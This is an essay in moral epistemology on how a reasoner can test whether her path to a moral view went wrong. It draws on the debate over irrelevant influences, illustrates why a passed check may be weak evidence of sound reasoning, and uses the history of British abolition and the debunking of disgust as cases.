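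Some odd outlooks do contain a sign of trouble. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will come on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that Street distinguishes two readings of the example. On one reading, the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets having booked an agonising operation for that day. He could notice this conflict between his earlier and later preferences. Caligula's preferences stay the same from day to day, so he has no such conflict to notice.

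### What a passed check is worth

Suppose Anna begins with a probability of 0.7 that her path was sound. If a check would be passed with probability a after a sound path and b after a flawed one, her confidence after passing it should be

0.7 × a / (0.7 × a + 0.3 × b).

The table compares self-endorsement, which almost any path produces, with a more demanding check.

| Check | Chance of passing after a sound path | Chance of passing after a flawed path | Confidence if passed | Confidence if failed |
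|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-endorsement | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| A more demanding check | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities for moral reasoning. But they show why Anna should not be reassured by how easily she approves of her own path. Although sound reasoners pass the first check more often than the second, passing the first is almost no evidence that she reasoned well, because flawed reasoners pass it nearly as often. A check is useful only to the extent that flawed reasoners are likely to fail it, so before relying on one, Anna should imagine that she did go wrong and work out what result she would then expect.

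### The petrol gauge

A worthless check can easily be mistaken for a long record of success. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her petrol gauge reads without knowing whether it works. One morning it reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right this time. After doing this every day for a month, she concludes that the gauge is excellent.

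Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Roxanne has learned nothing about whether the gauge is reliable. If it had been stuck on "full" all month, her record would have been just as perfect. In the formula, a and b are both 1, so her confidence doesn't change. Vogel used the example against theories on which a belief counts as knowledge simply because a reliable process produced it. If the gauge is reliable, these theories seem to imply that Roxanne can know it is without ever testing it.

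In the 1980s, William Alston called the underlying problem epistemic circularity. Someone who argues that perception is reliable by citing its past successes has to trust perception to accept her premises, because she found out about those successes by looking, even though the conclusion isn't itself one of the premises. Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable. He also saw that a crystal-ball gazer could give the same kind of argument for crystal balls, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust perception or crystal balls.

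Anna could easily bootstrap. She might test her principle about totals on fifty new cases, discount her horror whenever it conflicts with the principle, and conclude that the principle gives the right answer every time.

### Oxford or Harvard

Meeting Ben gave Anna higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether her reasoning was sound. Philosophers disagree about how to respond to such evidence, and they often use the philosopher G. A. Cohen's account of his own education as an example. In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. There he came to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean ("bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which hold because of how the world is. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) recounts that he later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept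 the distinction and Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. His choice of university was an irrelevant influence, meaning that it affected his belief but had no bearing on whether the belief was true.

Ronald Dworkin held that a person in this position may count himself lucky that his upbringing led him to the right view. Vavova objects that this would excuse ignoring even the most damning evidence. If someone learns that a hypnotist made him believe Portland is the capital of Maine, he should doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis is not evidence about Maine.

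Roger White suggests that anything worrying about such cases comes from disagreement, so Cohen's only problem is that other intelligent people think differently. Disagreement can't be the whole explanation because, as Vavova points out, if a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, nobody would disagree, but people should still worry if they learned about the brainwashing.

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, thinks the right response depends on how the university exerted its influence. If both universities teach the same standards of reasoning, but students apply them badly because they defer too much to local experts, Cohen should become less confident. He is like a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices she is flying high enough to risk oxygen deprivation, which impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling relaxed and sure of themselves.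 She should doubt the calculation even if it is flawless.

But perhaps the universities instil different standards, and the students apply them perfectly. Elga thinks Cohen then need not lower his confidence, since he has no evidence that he reasoned badly by his own standards. Cohen may find it unsettling that one university's standards must be wrong, but Elga considers this no more troubling than the general sceptical worry that a perfectly coherent outlook could be mistaken. Anna's book changed her standards, so on Elga's view she has no reason to reconsider after meeting Ben unless she also suspects that she misapplied them.

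Elga supports this with the story of Jill, who believes in God. Her parents prove to her that, when she was a baby, they tossed a coin to choose between two treatments for her, one that makes arguments for God's existence seem persuasive and one with the opposite effect. Elga argues that if nobody could reasonably stand by a judgment while thinking that a coin toss had determined it, then no reasonable person could learn that this had happened to her, which is absurd.

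Jill could apparently avoid the absurdity by accepting the story about the coin and suspending judgment about God. Elga rules this out by assuming that the treatment also determines how Jill responds to learning about it. Few influences also control that response. Anna's book, for example, changed her opinion of horror but not of coin tosses, so she can still consider what follows from chance having decided which book she read first.

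Schechter makes a related objection in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*. A person may follow her standards perfectly and then learn something that, by those same standards, should lower her confidence. He thinks this can happen with our ordinary standards, because we count it against a theory if it leaves a striking fact unexplained. It would be striking if standards that Anna picked up by chance were reliable about a wide range of moral questions. If nothing could explain that reliability, she should be less sure of it.

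Schechter contrasts two beliefs a person might have about how God gave her the standards she holds. In one, God chose the correct standards out of benevolence, and in the other, he chose them by tossing coins. She has no independent proof that her standards are correct in either case, but the second belief is much more unsettling. Elga's diagnosis can't explain the difference, since she knows in both cases that other coherent standards exist. Schechter allows that people may be unable to rationally doubt their most basic rules of reasoning. That exception seems fair, but a standard for how much weight to give horror is much less basic.

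### How much to set aside

Anna can't reassess her view by reasoning that a government may ruin the few, that Ben denies this, and that he must therefore have read the books in the wrong order. Christensen rules this out in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* with a principle he calls Independence, under which a person assessing someone else's opinion on a disputed question should not rely on the reasoning behind her own. For example, two friends with equally good records work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Both should become much less confident, and neither may argue that her own answer is right and the other must therefore have made a mistake.

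Christensen also describes a case where the evidence of error is about the reasoner. He imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that distorts people's algebra without their noticing. He watches tapes of earlier sessions in which he heatedly defends answers that are obviously wrong. If he then takes a pill that has an even chance of being the drug, he should be far less sure of his next answer, however clear it seems, but his taking the pill gives other people working on the same problem no reason to doubt their own answers.

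Taken too far, this policy leads to scepticism. A man in a foil hat tells Anna that almost everybody, including her, is deluded. If she sets aside everything he disputes, she has almost nothing left to show that she is the saner of the two. Christensen considers a rule that she must revise her opinion unless she has independent reason to think she is better placed than the man, but he prefers a rule that she must revise it only to the extent that she has independent reason to think the man is equally well placed. She and the man agree on so little that she has no strong independent reason to think this, so she can keep her opinions.

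Vavova makes the same distinction for irrelevant influences. In her example, participants in an experiment watch a video, read some data about pet therapy, and conclude that it works. The experimenters then reveal that the video primed half of them to read the data that way. Each participant has an independent reason to think it quite likely that she misread the data, and she can't rebut that reason by citing the data. An experimenter might conceivably have been primed too, but she has no evidence that this is at all likely, so she need not worry.

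Vavova concludes that people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. She rejects the stronger demand that they have independent reason to think they are not mistaken. If everything Cohen believed rested on the analytic–synthetic distinction, setting it aside would leave him unable to evaluate anything, including the suggestion that he was wrong.

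The weaker demand is more sensible, because the stronger would count against nearly everything anybody believes. But it has the awkward consequence that the more a bad path has reshaped a person's outlook, the less she is required to revise, because she has less left to assess it with. Caligula's values are wrong throughout, so he may have no independent reason to doubt them. The weaker demand would then not require him to revise them, but this is not evidence that he is right.

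Anna is in a better position. If she sets aside her conclusion and everything the two books contributed to it, she still knows that she and Ben started with the same views, read with the same care, and differ because they happened to read the books in a different order. None of this favours her order over his. If the question has one right answer, her confidence that she has found it should fall to about one half.

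### Two rational answers

Some philosophers would dispute that conclusion. *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield, 2014) defends permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational conclusion, because rational people can weigh it by different standards. Its main example is someone who grew up in a religious community and learns that she would have rejected the arguments that now persuade her if she had grown up elsewhere. If either conclusion would have been rational, this discovery gives her no reason to think she is irrational.

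The religious woman might still fear that her belief is false. Schoenfield replies with the example of a perfectly rational caveman who weighs the arguments about God without anyone's influence. If he knows that belief and disbelief would both be rational, and sets aside his own reasoning, he has no grounds for expecting his answer to be true. A rule that required the woman to give up her belief because it might be false would therefore require the caveman to give up his. No one could then rationally hold a belief in a permissive case, and permissivism would be false.

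This defends the woman's rationality well, but it does little to help someone who wants a reliable procedure. A procedure that leads to opposite answers depending on a coin toss is right at most half the time, however rational the people who follow it. Schoenfield accepts that nobody can justify their basic standards without relying on those standards. She also advises against taking a pill that would change one's standards, but says that someone who discovers they have already taken it need not worry.

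Anna read her books as an adult, so even on Schoenfield's view she may have cause for concern. Schoenfield is less sure that Cohen can keep his belief than that the religious woman can keep hers, because Cohen formed his as an adult. He already had standards before he went to Oxford, and his new belief may conflict with them in ways he has not noticed. A childhood belief is more likely to fit a person's other beliefs, which formed around it. But that fit shows only that the beliefs are consistent, and if the childhood belief is false, the fit makes the error harder to find.

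### Checks a reasoner can make

A discovery about one's path can be useful even if it doesn't settle what to believe. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", where learning of an irrelevant influence on a belief causes worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that learning this can still provide a reason to inquire further. Anna could inquire further in several ways.

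Anna could go through the considerations again in a different order. This can expose slips, forgotten arguments and the temporary effect of whatever she considered first. Repetition can justify great confidence when the methods would fail independently, as when Christensen imagines working out the bill on paper and then several times with a calculator. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, notes that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" can refer to one episode of reasoning or to a type of reasoning. Repeating a calculation produces a new episode of the same type, so it can reveal a slip in the first episode but probably not a fault in the type. Even if Anna reads the cases first this time, she already knows and accepts the evolutionary argument. She would learn something if her verdict changed, but she should expect it to stay the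 same even if her first reading misled her.

She needs someone like Ben to find out how the other order affects a reader, though comparing notes with him can't reveal an omission they share. She may also be tempted to dismiss him as biased, which *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015) calls "debunking". She could say the cases made him too attached to his horror, but he could reply that the evolutionary book made her too suspicious of hers, and neither accusation is better supported than the other. An accusation would be better supported if it applied to only one of them. Vavova suggests that if Harvard's leading critic of the distinction had been charismatic and his Oxford counterpart boring, Cohen could reasonably have thought the Harvard students more likely to have been swayed by charisma.

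Comparison is most informative when the two people agree about most other things. Christensen illustrates why with almanacs, of which 99 per cent are right 98 per cent of the time and the rest are right only 1 per cent of the time. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours on one fact, you should trust yours much less. If it contradicts yours on seventeen facts in a row, one of the two is almost certainly bad, and you can trust yours again if you have good reason to think it is the good one. A sufficiently self-assured Caligula could dismiss a kind stranger in the same way. He would find it harder to dismiss a thousand kind strangers who agreed with one another, unless he could explain their agreement by a shared upbringing.

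A record of earlier views can help where memory can't. Before opening either book, Anna could have written down her verdicts on a few dozen cases, how sure she was of each, and what sort of argument she would accept as a reason to change her mind. Afterwards she could see which verdicts had changed, and whether for a reason she would have accepted beforehand. This would expose gradual drift, such as that of the altruist who reads the corrupting novel a chapter at a time. A flawed path is also less likely to pass this check than a test of self-endorsement, because she recorded her standards before the path began. But the record can't show whether she changed for the worse. A man who grew up despising foreigners and later stopped would find that his younger self disapproved, even though he had changed for the better.

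The most independent check is to test the factual premises. Anna's first book attributes the horror at sacrificing individuals to life in small bands. Psychologists and anthropologists can look for evidence of this without taking a view on what governments may do. If the claim is false, she has lost her reason for discounting the horror and can see this by her present standards. But a person can have all the facts right and still be wrong about which of them matter, like Caligula, who knows exactly how much his victims suffer but doesn't see that as a reason to stop.

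Finally, she can ask who gains from the conclusion. Suppose a man decides that he has no duty to visit his sick mother. He should consider whether the same arguments would have persuaded him if they had implied that he must visit her every day. This can reveal motivated reasoning, including the kind that serves a whole profession or class. It can't show that a convenient conclusion is false, and someone who rejects every convenient conclusion will reject some true ones. Anna and Ben gain nothing from their answers, so the check doesn't help them. It also fails when everyone she could consult gains from the same conclusion, as meat eaters may when they discuss animals.

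An error could escape all these checks. Suppose something matters a great deal, but Anna has never given it any weight, and Ben and everyone else she could ask give it none either. She has no false factual beliefs about it, and no one in particular profits from ignoring it. Whole societies have been in roughly this position and later discovered their mistake, but Anna can't tell from her own case whether her society is making such a mistake.

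This possibility limits how confident repeated checking can make her. In the earlier example, flawed paths had a total probability of 0.3. Suppose that 0.2 of this comes from errors that the demanding check usually catches, which pass only one time in twenty. The other 0.1 comes from errors that no available check catches, which pass with probability 0.8, as sound reasoning does. Flawed paths still pass 30 per cent of the time on average, and passing once still raises her confidence to 0.86. If every flawed path had the same independent 0.3 chance of passing a second check, passing that too would raise her confidence to 0.94. With the undetectable errors included, it rises only to 0.87, and however many such checks she passes, it can never exceed 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 0.875. To go higher, she would need a check that could catch some of the errors that all her present checks miss.

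## How past moral errors came to be recognised

History offers some evidence on whether people can find an error that their own outlook hides. British opinion on slavery is a good case because it changed greatly and fairly quickly. Agnes Tam recounts in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that only a few clergymen and members of the elite opposed slavery before the 1770s, and that the general public saw the slave trade as a necessary evil. Campaigners founded a society against the trade in 1787. Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Some people therefore held both outlooks in one lifetime and left a record of the change.

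### John Newton's change of mind

John Newton, the clergyman who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", had been a slave trader. According to Spartacus Educational's *John Newton*, he found a new faith in God after surviving an Atlantic storm in March 1748, and went on working on slave ships. He commanded three slaving voyages between 1750 and 1754 and was about to sail on a fourth when sudden illness made him give up the ship. He condemned the trade in print in 1788, thirty-four years later.

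Newton's conversion had not made him doubt the slave trade. In *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade*, he writes that he "never had a scruple" at the time and that no friend suggested one. He believed Providence had given him this work, and that his only duty was to treat the captives as humanely as his own safety allowed. He admits that his memory has faded, but he had said the same in an autobiography of 1764, long before there was an abolition campaign to impress, so this was probably not an excuse he made up in old age. In an extract reproduced by Bible Teaching Program, he says that he never doubted the trade was lawful and that people considered it a genteel occupation.

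Ignorance of the facts doesn't explain this. Newton had himself spent about eighteen months on the African coast as little better than a slave. On one voyage as mate, he left Africa with 218 captives, and 62 of them died during the crossing. He had seen captives tortured with thumbscrews. When he accused Africans of cheating him, they would ask whether he took them for white men. He knew that the captives rejected what he was doing to them, but he treated this as a security problem and kept the men in irons because he assumed they would try to free themselves.

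Newton blames the nation's earlier blindness on "inattention and interest" and doesn't describe a moment of insight. He says that other people had recently set out the evils of the slave trade so fully that political expedience was almost the only remaining objection to ending it. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* likewise links his horror to the period when abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. He may have had private doubts earlier. The most likely reading is that the campaign made him look again at things he had known for decades, at a time when he no longer earned his living from the trade.

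He also thought that no other way of making money, not even highway robbery, did more than the trade to destroy a person's moral sense, though he would have liked to count himself an exception. If he was right, the trade damaged the standards that a trader needed to see what was wrong with it.

### Why argument moved few owners

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses the history of abolition to study how societies correct moral mistakes. She holds that sound moral principles are ones that everybody living under them could accept, so finding them is partly an empirical matter. In her view, unaccountable power is a major obstacle, because people who can enforce their wishes find it very hard to tell what they want from what is right. They distort the facts or the principles, often without noticing, until what they want seems right.

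Argument alone does little to correct moral errors. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist minister and slaveholder who edited a proslavery paper in South Carolina. In 1835 he read a textbook chapter which argued that slavery violated the slaves' right to liberty. The argument shook him, and he could not refute it without giving up his republican principles, but he went on justifying slavery. He later freed slaves and joined the abolitionists, so the argument may have worked slowly, but most slaveholders who met such arguments never did the same.

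Even opponents of slavery could reason badly about it. Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, accepted that slavery violated human rights but wanted to phase it out over decades. According to Tam, he imagined that freed slaves would form mobs and take revenge, and that their masters could meanwhile teach them to use freedom responsibly, although he knew that masters had raped and murdered them. Yet he demanded equal rights for women immediately. In the podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Examining Ethics, 2018), Anderson takes the difference as a sign of bias. The comparison is fair because it holds Condorcet to his own principle. He could have answered that he expected no violence from women, but that answer depends on his own prediction about people he had not consulted.

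### What resistance, petitions and emancipation added

American slaveholders argued at length that their slaves were better off than free workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south in any numbers to ask for enslavement. A person can accept this evidence without first agreeing that slavery is wrong. She treats other acts of resistance, such as breaking tools or leaving the plantation without a pass, as declarations that the slaves did not accept the rules. But Newton had expected resistance on every voyage and drawn no moral conclusion from it. Resistance seems to have changed minds in Britain only once other people treated it as a complaint that deserved an answer.

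Abolitionists persuaded many Britons to oppose slavery by publishing testimony, organising petitions and boycotting sugar. Anderson considers mass protest strong evidence that people cannot live together on the existing terms. But a petition, like a majority vote, can be wrong about what is right, because the people who sign it may share the same mistakes. Testimony could also correct the campaigners themselves. White abolitionists tended to dwell on cruelty and ask for pity, and black abolitionists replied that the aim should be freedom and full legal rights.

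Tam objects that the campaign against the slave trade does not fit Anderson's account, because the enslaved people in the colonies took no equal or direct part in it and most of the petitioners were white Britons. Tam also thinks that Britons widely understood that slavery was wrong before the movement began, but went along with the trade because their shared idea of British honour supported it. The abolitionists then persuaded them that honour required ending it. If Tam is right, Britons were mainly deciding to act on something they already knew rather than discovering an error.

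Newton's pamphlet gives each side some support. He hopes to see the trade removed as a stain on the national character, and he discusses the British sailors who died in it, about 1,500 a year by his estimate, before he turns to the Africans. Both points support Tam. But Newton also says that he had no scruples as a trader, so at least one trader really was mistaken. Tam's point about participation is also weaker for the act of 1833. In the 1820s enslaved people across the empire brought complaints against their owners before colonial magistrates, and abolitionists in London cited the case files when they pressed for immediate emancipation.

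Emancipation then tested some predictions. Parliament, which shared a little of Condorcet's caution, made most former slaves work unpaid for their old masters for up to 45 hours a week. It meant this to last six years but ended it after four, in 1838. The revenge Condorcet had imagined did not follow in Jamaica. But white observers saw that freed people there and elsewhere grew food instead of sugar and refused to work long hours, and many concluded that they were lazy. As Tam reports, Anderson answers that the freed people were feeding themselves, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. They also refused to work under a master, an independence that whites admired in one another. The same harvest figures could therefore support opposite conclusions. Anderson argues that such experiments are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected helps to design and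 interpret them.

### Sympathy against principle

A person's feelings can also conflict with the principles he has learned. In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck, a boy from slaveholding Missouri, helps a slave named Jim to escape. As they near free territory, Huck's conscience torments him for helping to rob Jim's owner, who has never harmed him. He sets off to turn Jim in, but Jim calls him his only friend. When two slave hunters ask about the man on the raft, Huck says the man is white, and he believes he has done wrong through weakness.

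Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that Huck can give plenty of reasons for betraying Jim and none for protecting him. He protects Jim only out of sympathy, and he is right to. Huck decides afterwards to have nothing more to do with morality. It doesn't occur to him that he could still live by principles but revise the ones about slavery. Bennett thinks people should question their principles when their sympathies conflict with them, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when his experience of the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a near-pacifist. Huck could no more defend his feeling for Jim by argument than Anna could defend her horror at sacrificing individuals.

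Bennett refuses to give sympathy "a blank cheque", however. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should hand the child over anyway. A soldier fighting the Nazis might rightly refuse to let the horrors he saw turn him into a pacifist. But Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi extermination camps, described his own work in similar terms, as a painful duty that decent men carried out against their feelings. Someone whose principles and sympathies conflict can't tell from the conflict alone whether he is in the mother's position or Himmler's.

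Sympathy is also selective. Huck feels for Jim, who has shared a raft with him, but he is shocked that Jim would steal his own children from an owner Huck has never met. Newton tried to be humane to his captives without doubting that selling them was permissible. Twain published the novel almost twenty years after slavery ended in the United States, for readers who mostly knew that slavery was wrong. The story is a convincing example of a feeling that is sounder than a principle, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

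### Conditions that favour correction

Anderson expects moral correction when people at the bottom can disrupt ordinary life, because the powerful have little reason to listen before then. In *Moral Progress* (2021), the philosopher Philip Kitcher puts more weight on conversation. He thinks a society should look for solutions that everyone affected could live with after they had all discussed the problem, using accurate information and taking one another's needs seriously. He recognises that oppressed people may have learned to accept their position, so a society cannot simply wait for them to complain.

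Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that whether people extend moral concern to outsiders depends on their circumstances. In their view, humans evolved to become hostile to other groups when they see signs of danger, such as disease, scarcity or violent competition between groups. Security and prosperity make people more receptive, unless somebody convinces them that outsiders are a threat.

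British abolition partly fits each account. Fear of revolution stalled the campaign in the 1790s, as Buchanan and Powell would predict, yet Parliament banned the trade in 1807 while Britain was still at war with France. A large slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831 probably hastened emancipation, which fits Anderson's account, but slaves had been rebelling for centuries without that result. Kitcher's ideal discussion never took place. The accounts are compatible, and it seems plausible that protest achieves more when the public is not frightened. But they all rest on fairly few episodes, which the philosophers chose because they already regarded them as progress.

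### The objection that winners judge

A sceptic will object that we approve of abolition because of values the abolitionists handed down to us. If the slaveholders had won, their descendants might be just as pleased with the outcome and call it progress. Our approval could then be merely our society endorsing its own values.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, tries to avoid begging the question by evaluating how a change in norms came about. If people changed their norms because they learned something, by reducing bias or trying out new ways of living, we have reason to think the new norms are better. In the podcast interview she compares this with blinded drug trials, whose results deserve more trust but may still be wrong. Her answer works only if we can recognise learning without relying on the values that resulted from it.

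The removal of factual error passes this test easily. Whatever anyone thinks about equality, slaves were not content and were capable of living in freedom. A defence of slavery that relied on denying these facts failed by its own standards. But Newton had few factual errors to correct, and an owner who cared only about profit could have accepted all the facts and still kept slaves.

Including the people affected helps more, but makes the procedure less neutral. Slaves knew things about slavery that nobody else did, so even a slaveholder who wanted to know the truth had reason to listen to them. A believer in natural hierarchy would still deny that the slaves' refusal to accept it made slavery wrong. Slaveholders also did not accept abolition, which is a problem for Anderson's own standard of what everyone could accept. She can reply that slaveholders were defending power over others while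 slaves were asking to be free of it, but this already assumes a view about which complaints are legitimate. Rawls's rule against judgments made with a personal stake would, if applied strictly, exclude the judgments of both sides, which seems a good reason not to apply it strictly.

Another answer is that people who know both positions tend to move in one direction. Newton and Brisbane each went from practising slavery to condemning it, and it is hard to name people who went the other way after long experience of both. Some communities did, though. Georgia's founders banned slavery there in 1735, and the colony lifted the ban in 1751 after years of petitions from settlers. Nor is one-way change enough to show improvement, since the novel that turns altruists into egoists also works in one direction.

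A change of mind is better evidence when the person loses by it. The Georgia settlers wanted cheap labour, whereas Brisbane gave up valuable property. Without settling whether slavery was wrong, a historian could check how many people changed their minds in each direction and what they lost by it. If most of those who lost by changing their minds came to oppose slavery, as seems likely, self-interest can't explain their conversion. They might still have been wrong, since people also make sacrifices for terrible causes, but their conversion and the factual errors together support abolition much more strongly than the winners' approval alone.

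The case that abolition corrected a moral error would be stronger if many societies had reached it independently, but there is little evidence that they did. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown argues that lasting and successful moral advocacy against slavery arose only once, in the British movement of the eighteenth century, and then spread. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he traces its timing to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. Today's worldwide agreement is therefore not the result of many separate inquiries. Slaves in many societies independently rejected their own enslavement, but not necessarily slavery itself, and freed slaves in ancient Rome often bought slaves of their own. This history suggests that a society can overlook a moral error for a very long time, but not that abolition was a mistake, since a true discovery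 may happen only once.

### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably committing a grave wrong without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility. His first argument is inductive. Nearly every earlier society committed such wrongs, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought well of themselves. The Romans, for example, prided themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. It would be surprising if ours were the first generation to get everything right, especially since Williams's parents grew up with racial segregation.

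We have reason to worry about our own moral errors even if, as a sceptic may object, this argument condemns past societies by present standards. If those standards are roughly right, almost everyone before us was badly mistaken, and we have little reason to think ourselves exempt. If they are badly wrong, we are probably making serious mistakes now by acting on them.

Williams's second argument is that we can go wrong in many ways. We may be mistaken about who matters, what harms them, or what we owe to the poor, prisoners or future generations. Suppose there are fifteen independent issues, and on each we are 95 per cent confident that we are not committing a catastrophe. The chance that we are right about all fifteen is 0.95¹⁵, or 46 per cent, so we are more likely than not to be wrong about at least one.

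The result depends on how the possible errors are related. If no two of them could occur together, the chance of at least one would rise from 54 to 75 per cent. Williams points out that some exclude each other, since we can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If the errors always occurred together, the chance would be 5 per cent. A shared upbringing probably makes some of them, but hardly all, occur together. Williams also thinks that fifteen is too short a list and that some of the probabilities are well above 5 per cent.

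Williams addresses his argument to moral realists. In a 2025 comment on a forum copy of a blog post about his paper, one reader objected that people a century from now may well condemn us, but that "there's no one true reference frame" from which to do so. This objection rejects Williams's assumption of realism but doesn't refute his argument. The argument also doesn't need full realism, because an idealising subjectivist can also worry that most of us are doing something we would be appalled by if we were better informed, provided that our idealised selves agree about it.

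Since we don't know what the wrong is, Williams recommends preparing to discover and correct it. He wants faster progress in ethics and science, savings to pay for reform, and laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. As an example of what to avoid, he cites an amendment to the American constitution that Congress passed in 1861 but the states never ratified, which would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery. Williams would accept sacrifices on the scale of a war, including some loss of privacy. He concedes that such measures might also be wrong, which is a reason to begin with those that are easy to reverse.

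The blog post, which borrows Williams's title, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, suggests that the farms producing nearly all our meat may be such a catastrophe, a possibility many people have already noticed. If this is a moral error, it will be harder to correct than slavery was, because animals can struggle and try to escape but cannot testify, sign petitions or dispute a farmer's account of how well they live.

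## Revising one's own standards

If a society is committing a wrong it has not noticed, its members may have to change their standards before they can notice it. But they can judge a proposed change only by standards they already have. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath described a similar problem in science. In *Protocol Sentences*, he denies that science can start from sentences established beyond doubt, and compares us to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. *Otto Neurath's Isotype and his philosophy of language* (History and Philosophy of the Language Sciences, 2013) gives a fuller translation, in which the sailors can never take the ship apart in dry dock and rebuild it from the best components. In an earlier version, from 1921, they have to replace each beam as soon as they remove it, while the rest of the ship supports them.

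A moral reasoner can examine any of her standards, including her respect for consistency and her trust in sympathy, but not all of them at once, because she needs some to examine the others. The order in which she revises them may also affect the result, since she judges each later revision partly by the standards she adopted in earlier ones.

The comparison with repairing a ship is too comforting in one respect. A badly repaired ship leaks whatever the sailors think of their work, and failed predictions likewise reveal mistaken beliefs about the world. But someone who adopts a bad moral standard may live by it for decades without anything going wrong that she would recognise as a failure.

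### Giving up trust in disgust

Daniel Kelly argues in *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology* that nobody should take disgust as a sign that an act is wrong. Someone who has always done so could reach a similar conclusion without giving up the rest of their morality.

1. He finds a case in which disgust conflicts with judgments he trusts more. Marriages between people of different races disgusted his grandparents, and he picked up the feeling as a boy. Two of his friends now have such a marriage. They chose each other freely and harm nobody, so he is sure that they are doing nothing wrong.
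2. He looks for similar cases. Bet On It's *How Wise Is Repugnance?* lists vaccination, dissection and Caesarean sections among the things that once repelled people. Martin also thinks it wrong to cheat on his taxes or pass on gossip that he promised to keep to himself, and neither disgusts him.
3. He looks for an explanation. According to Kelly, disgust combines a mechanism that evolved to protect the gut from poison with another that evolved to protect the body from infection. Disgust raises many false alarms, because eating something poisonous costs far more than refusing a good meal. It later became attached to social norms and group boundaries but kept its old features, including the fear of contamination by contact.
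4. He applies a general rule about evidence. If a psychological mechanism is faulty in a relevant way, and he can tell which of his judgments it influences, he should discount its influence. He already follows this rule with optical illusions.
5. He goes back over his moral judgments. A carer who torments her patients disgusts him, but he can condemn her for her cruelty alone. His objection to human cloning turns out to rest on nothing except revulsion, so he suspends it until he finds another reason.

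Martin relies throughout on judgments about harm and consent, some biology, and a rule about evidence. He can examine any of these later, but he does not have to establish them first.

It is less clear whether he should ignore disgust altogether. One reply from its defenders, reported in Fischer's *Disgust as Heuristic*, is that the usual objections would discredit every emotion, since all emotions raise false alarms, vary between cultures and evolved for purposes that don't quite match their present moral use. This reply only partly succeeds, because the fear of contamination by contact is peculiar to disgust. But Kelly admits that he cannot say in general what makes a mechanism "problematic", so the reasoner has to decide case by case, using whatever standards he has left.

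The other reply is that the objections show that disgust can mislead people, but not that it usually does. Fischer suggests that disgust triggers a rule of thumb that something is wrong if it is disgusting and we wouldn't do it. This rule might work fairly well among people whose customs are decent, but Martin's grandparents could have followed it faithfully and still been wrong. His evidence supports the conclusion that disgust is not enough to condemn anything, which is weaker than Kelly's view that it has no authority at all.

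Several things could have blocked the revision. If Martin had trusted disgust more than his judgments about harm and consent, he would have decided at the first step that his friends were doing wrong and that he had become lax. The bioethicist Leon Kass, who opposed cloning, held that repugnance can express a wisdom that we can't fully put into words. Someone who believed this about every case would never count the lack of a supporting reason against a feeling of disgust. (Kass did not go that far. As Bet On It points out, he conceded that people are sometimes right to accept what used to repel them.)

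The revision would also have failed if Martin's other judgments had depended on disgust. If he had thought that the marriage polluted the couple's families, he would not have called it harmless. And Kelly's explanation would have left him unmoved if he had decided years earlier, as Ben did about the argument in Anna's first book, that the origin of a moral feeling has no bearing on its authority. So this revision, too, depends on what the reasoner encountered first.

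Anna's decision to discount her horror at sacrificing individuals has the same form as Martin's decision to discount his disgust. His is better supported because most people who still trust disgust agree with him about his friends' marriage, so he can show them a case in which they too think disgust is mistaken. Anna can't do this with Ben, because he thinks horror is right in the cases where she thinks it misleads people.

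### A magazine that reviews magazines

Martin replaced one standard and kept the rest. A person might also wonder whether her standards as a whole could support adopting a rival set. Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), considers this question for methods of learning from evidence. Such a method assigns a probability to every hypothesis, so one can use it to estimate the accuracy of various methods, including itself. Lewis calls a method immodest if its estimated accuracy, calculated using the method itself, is at least as high as any rival's. Anyone who trusts a method that isn't immodest has reason to switch to a rival, so her trust in it cannot be stable.

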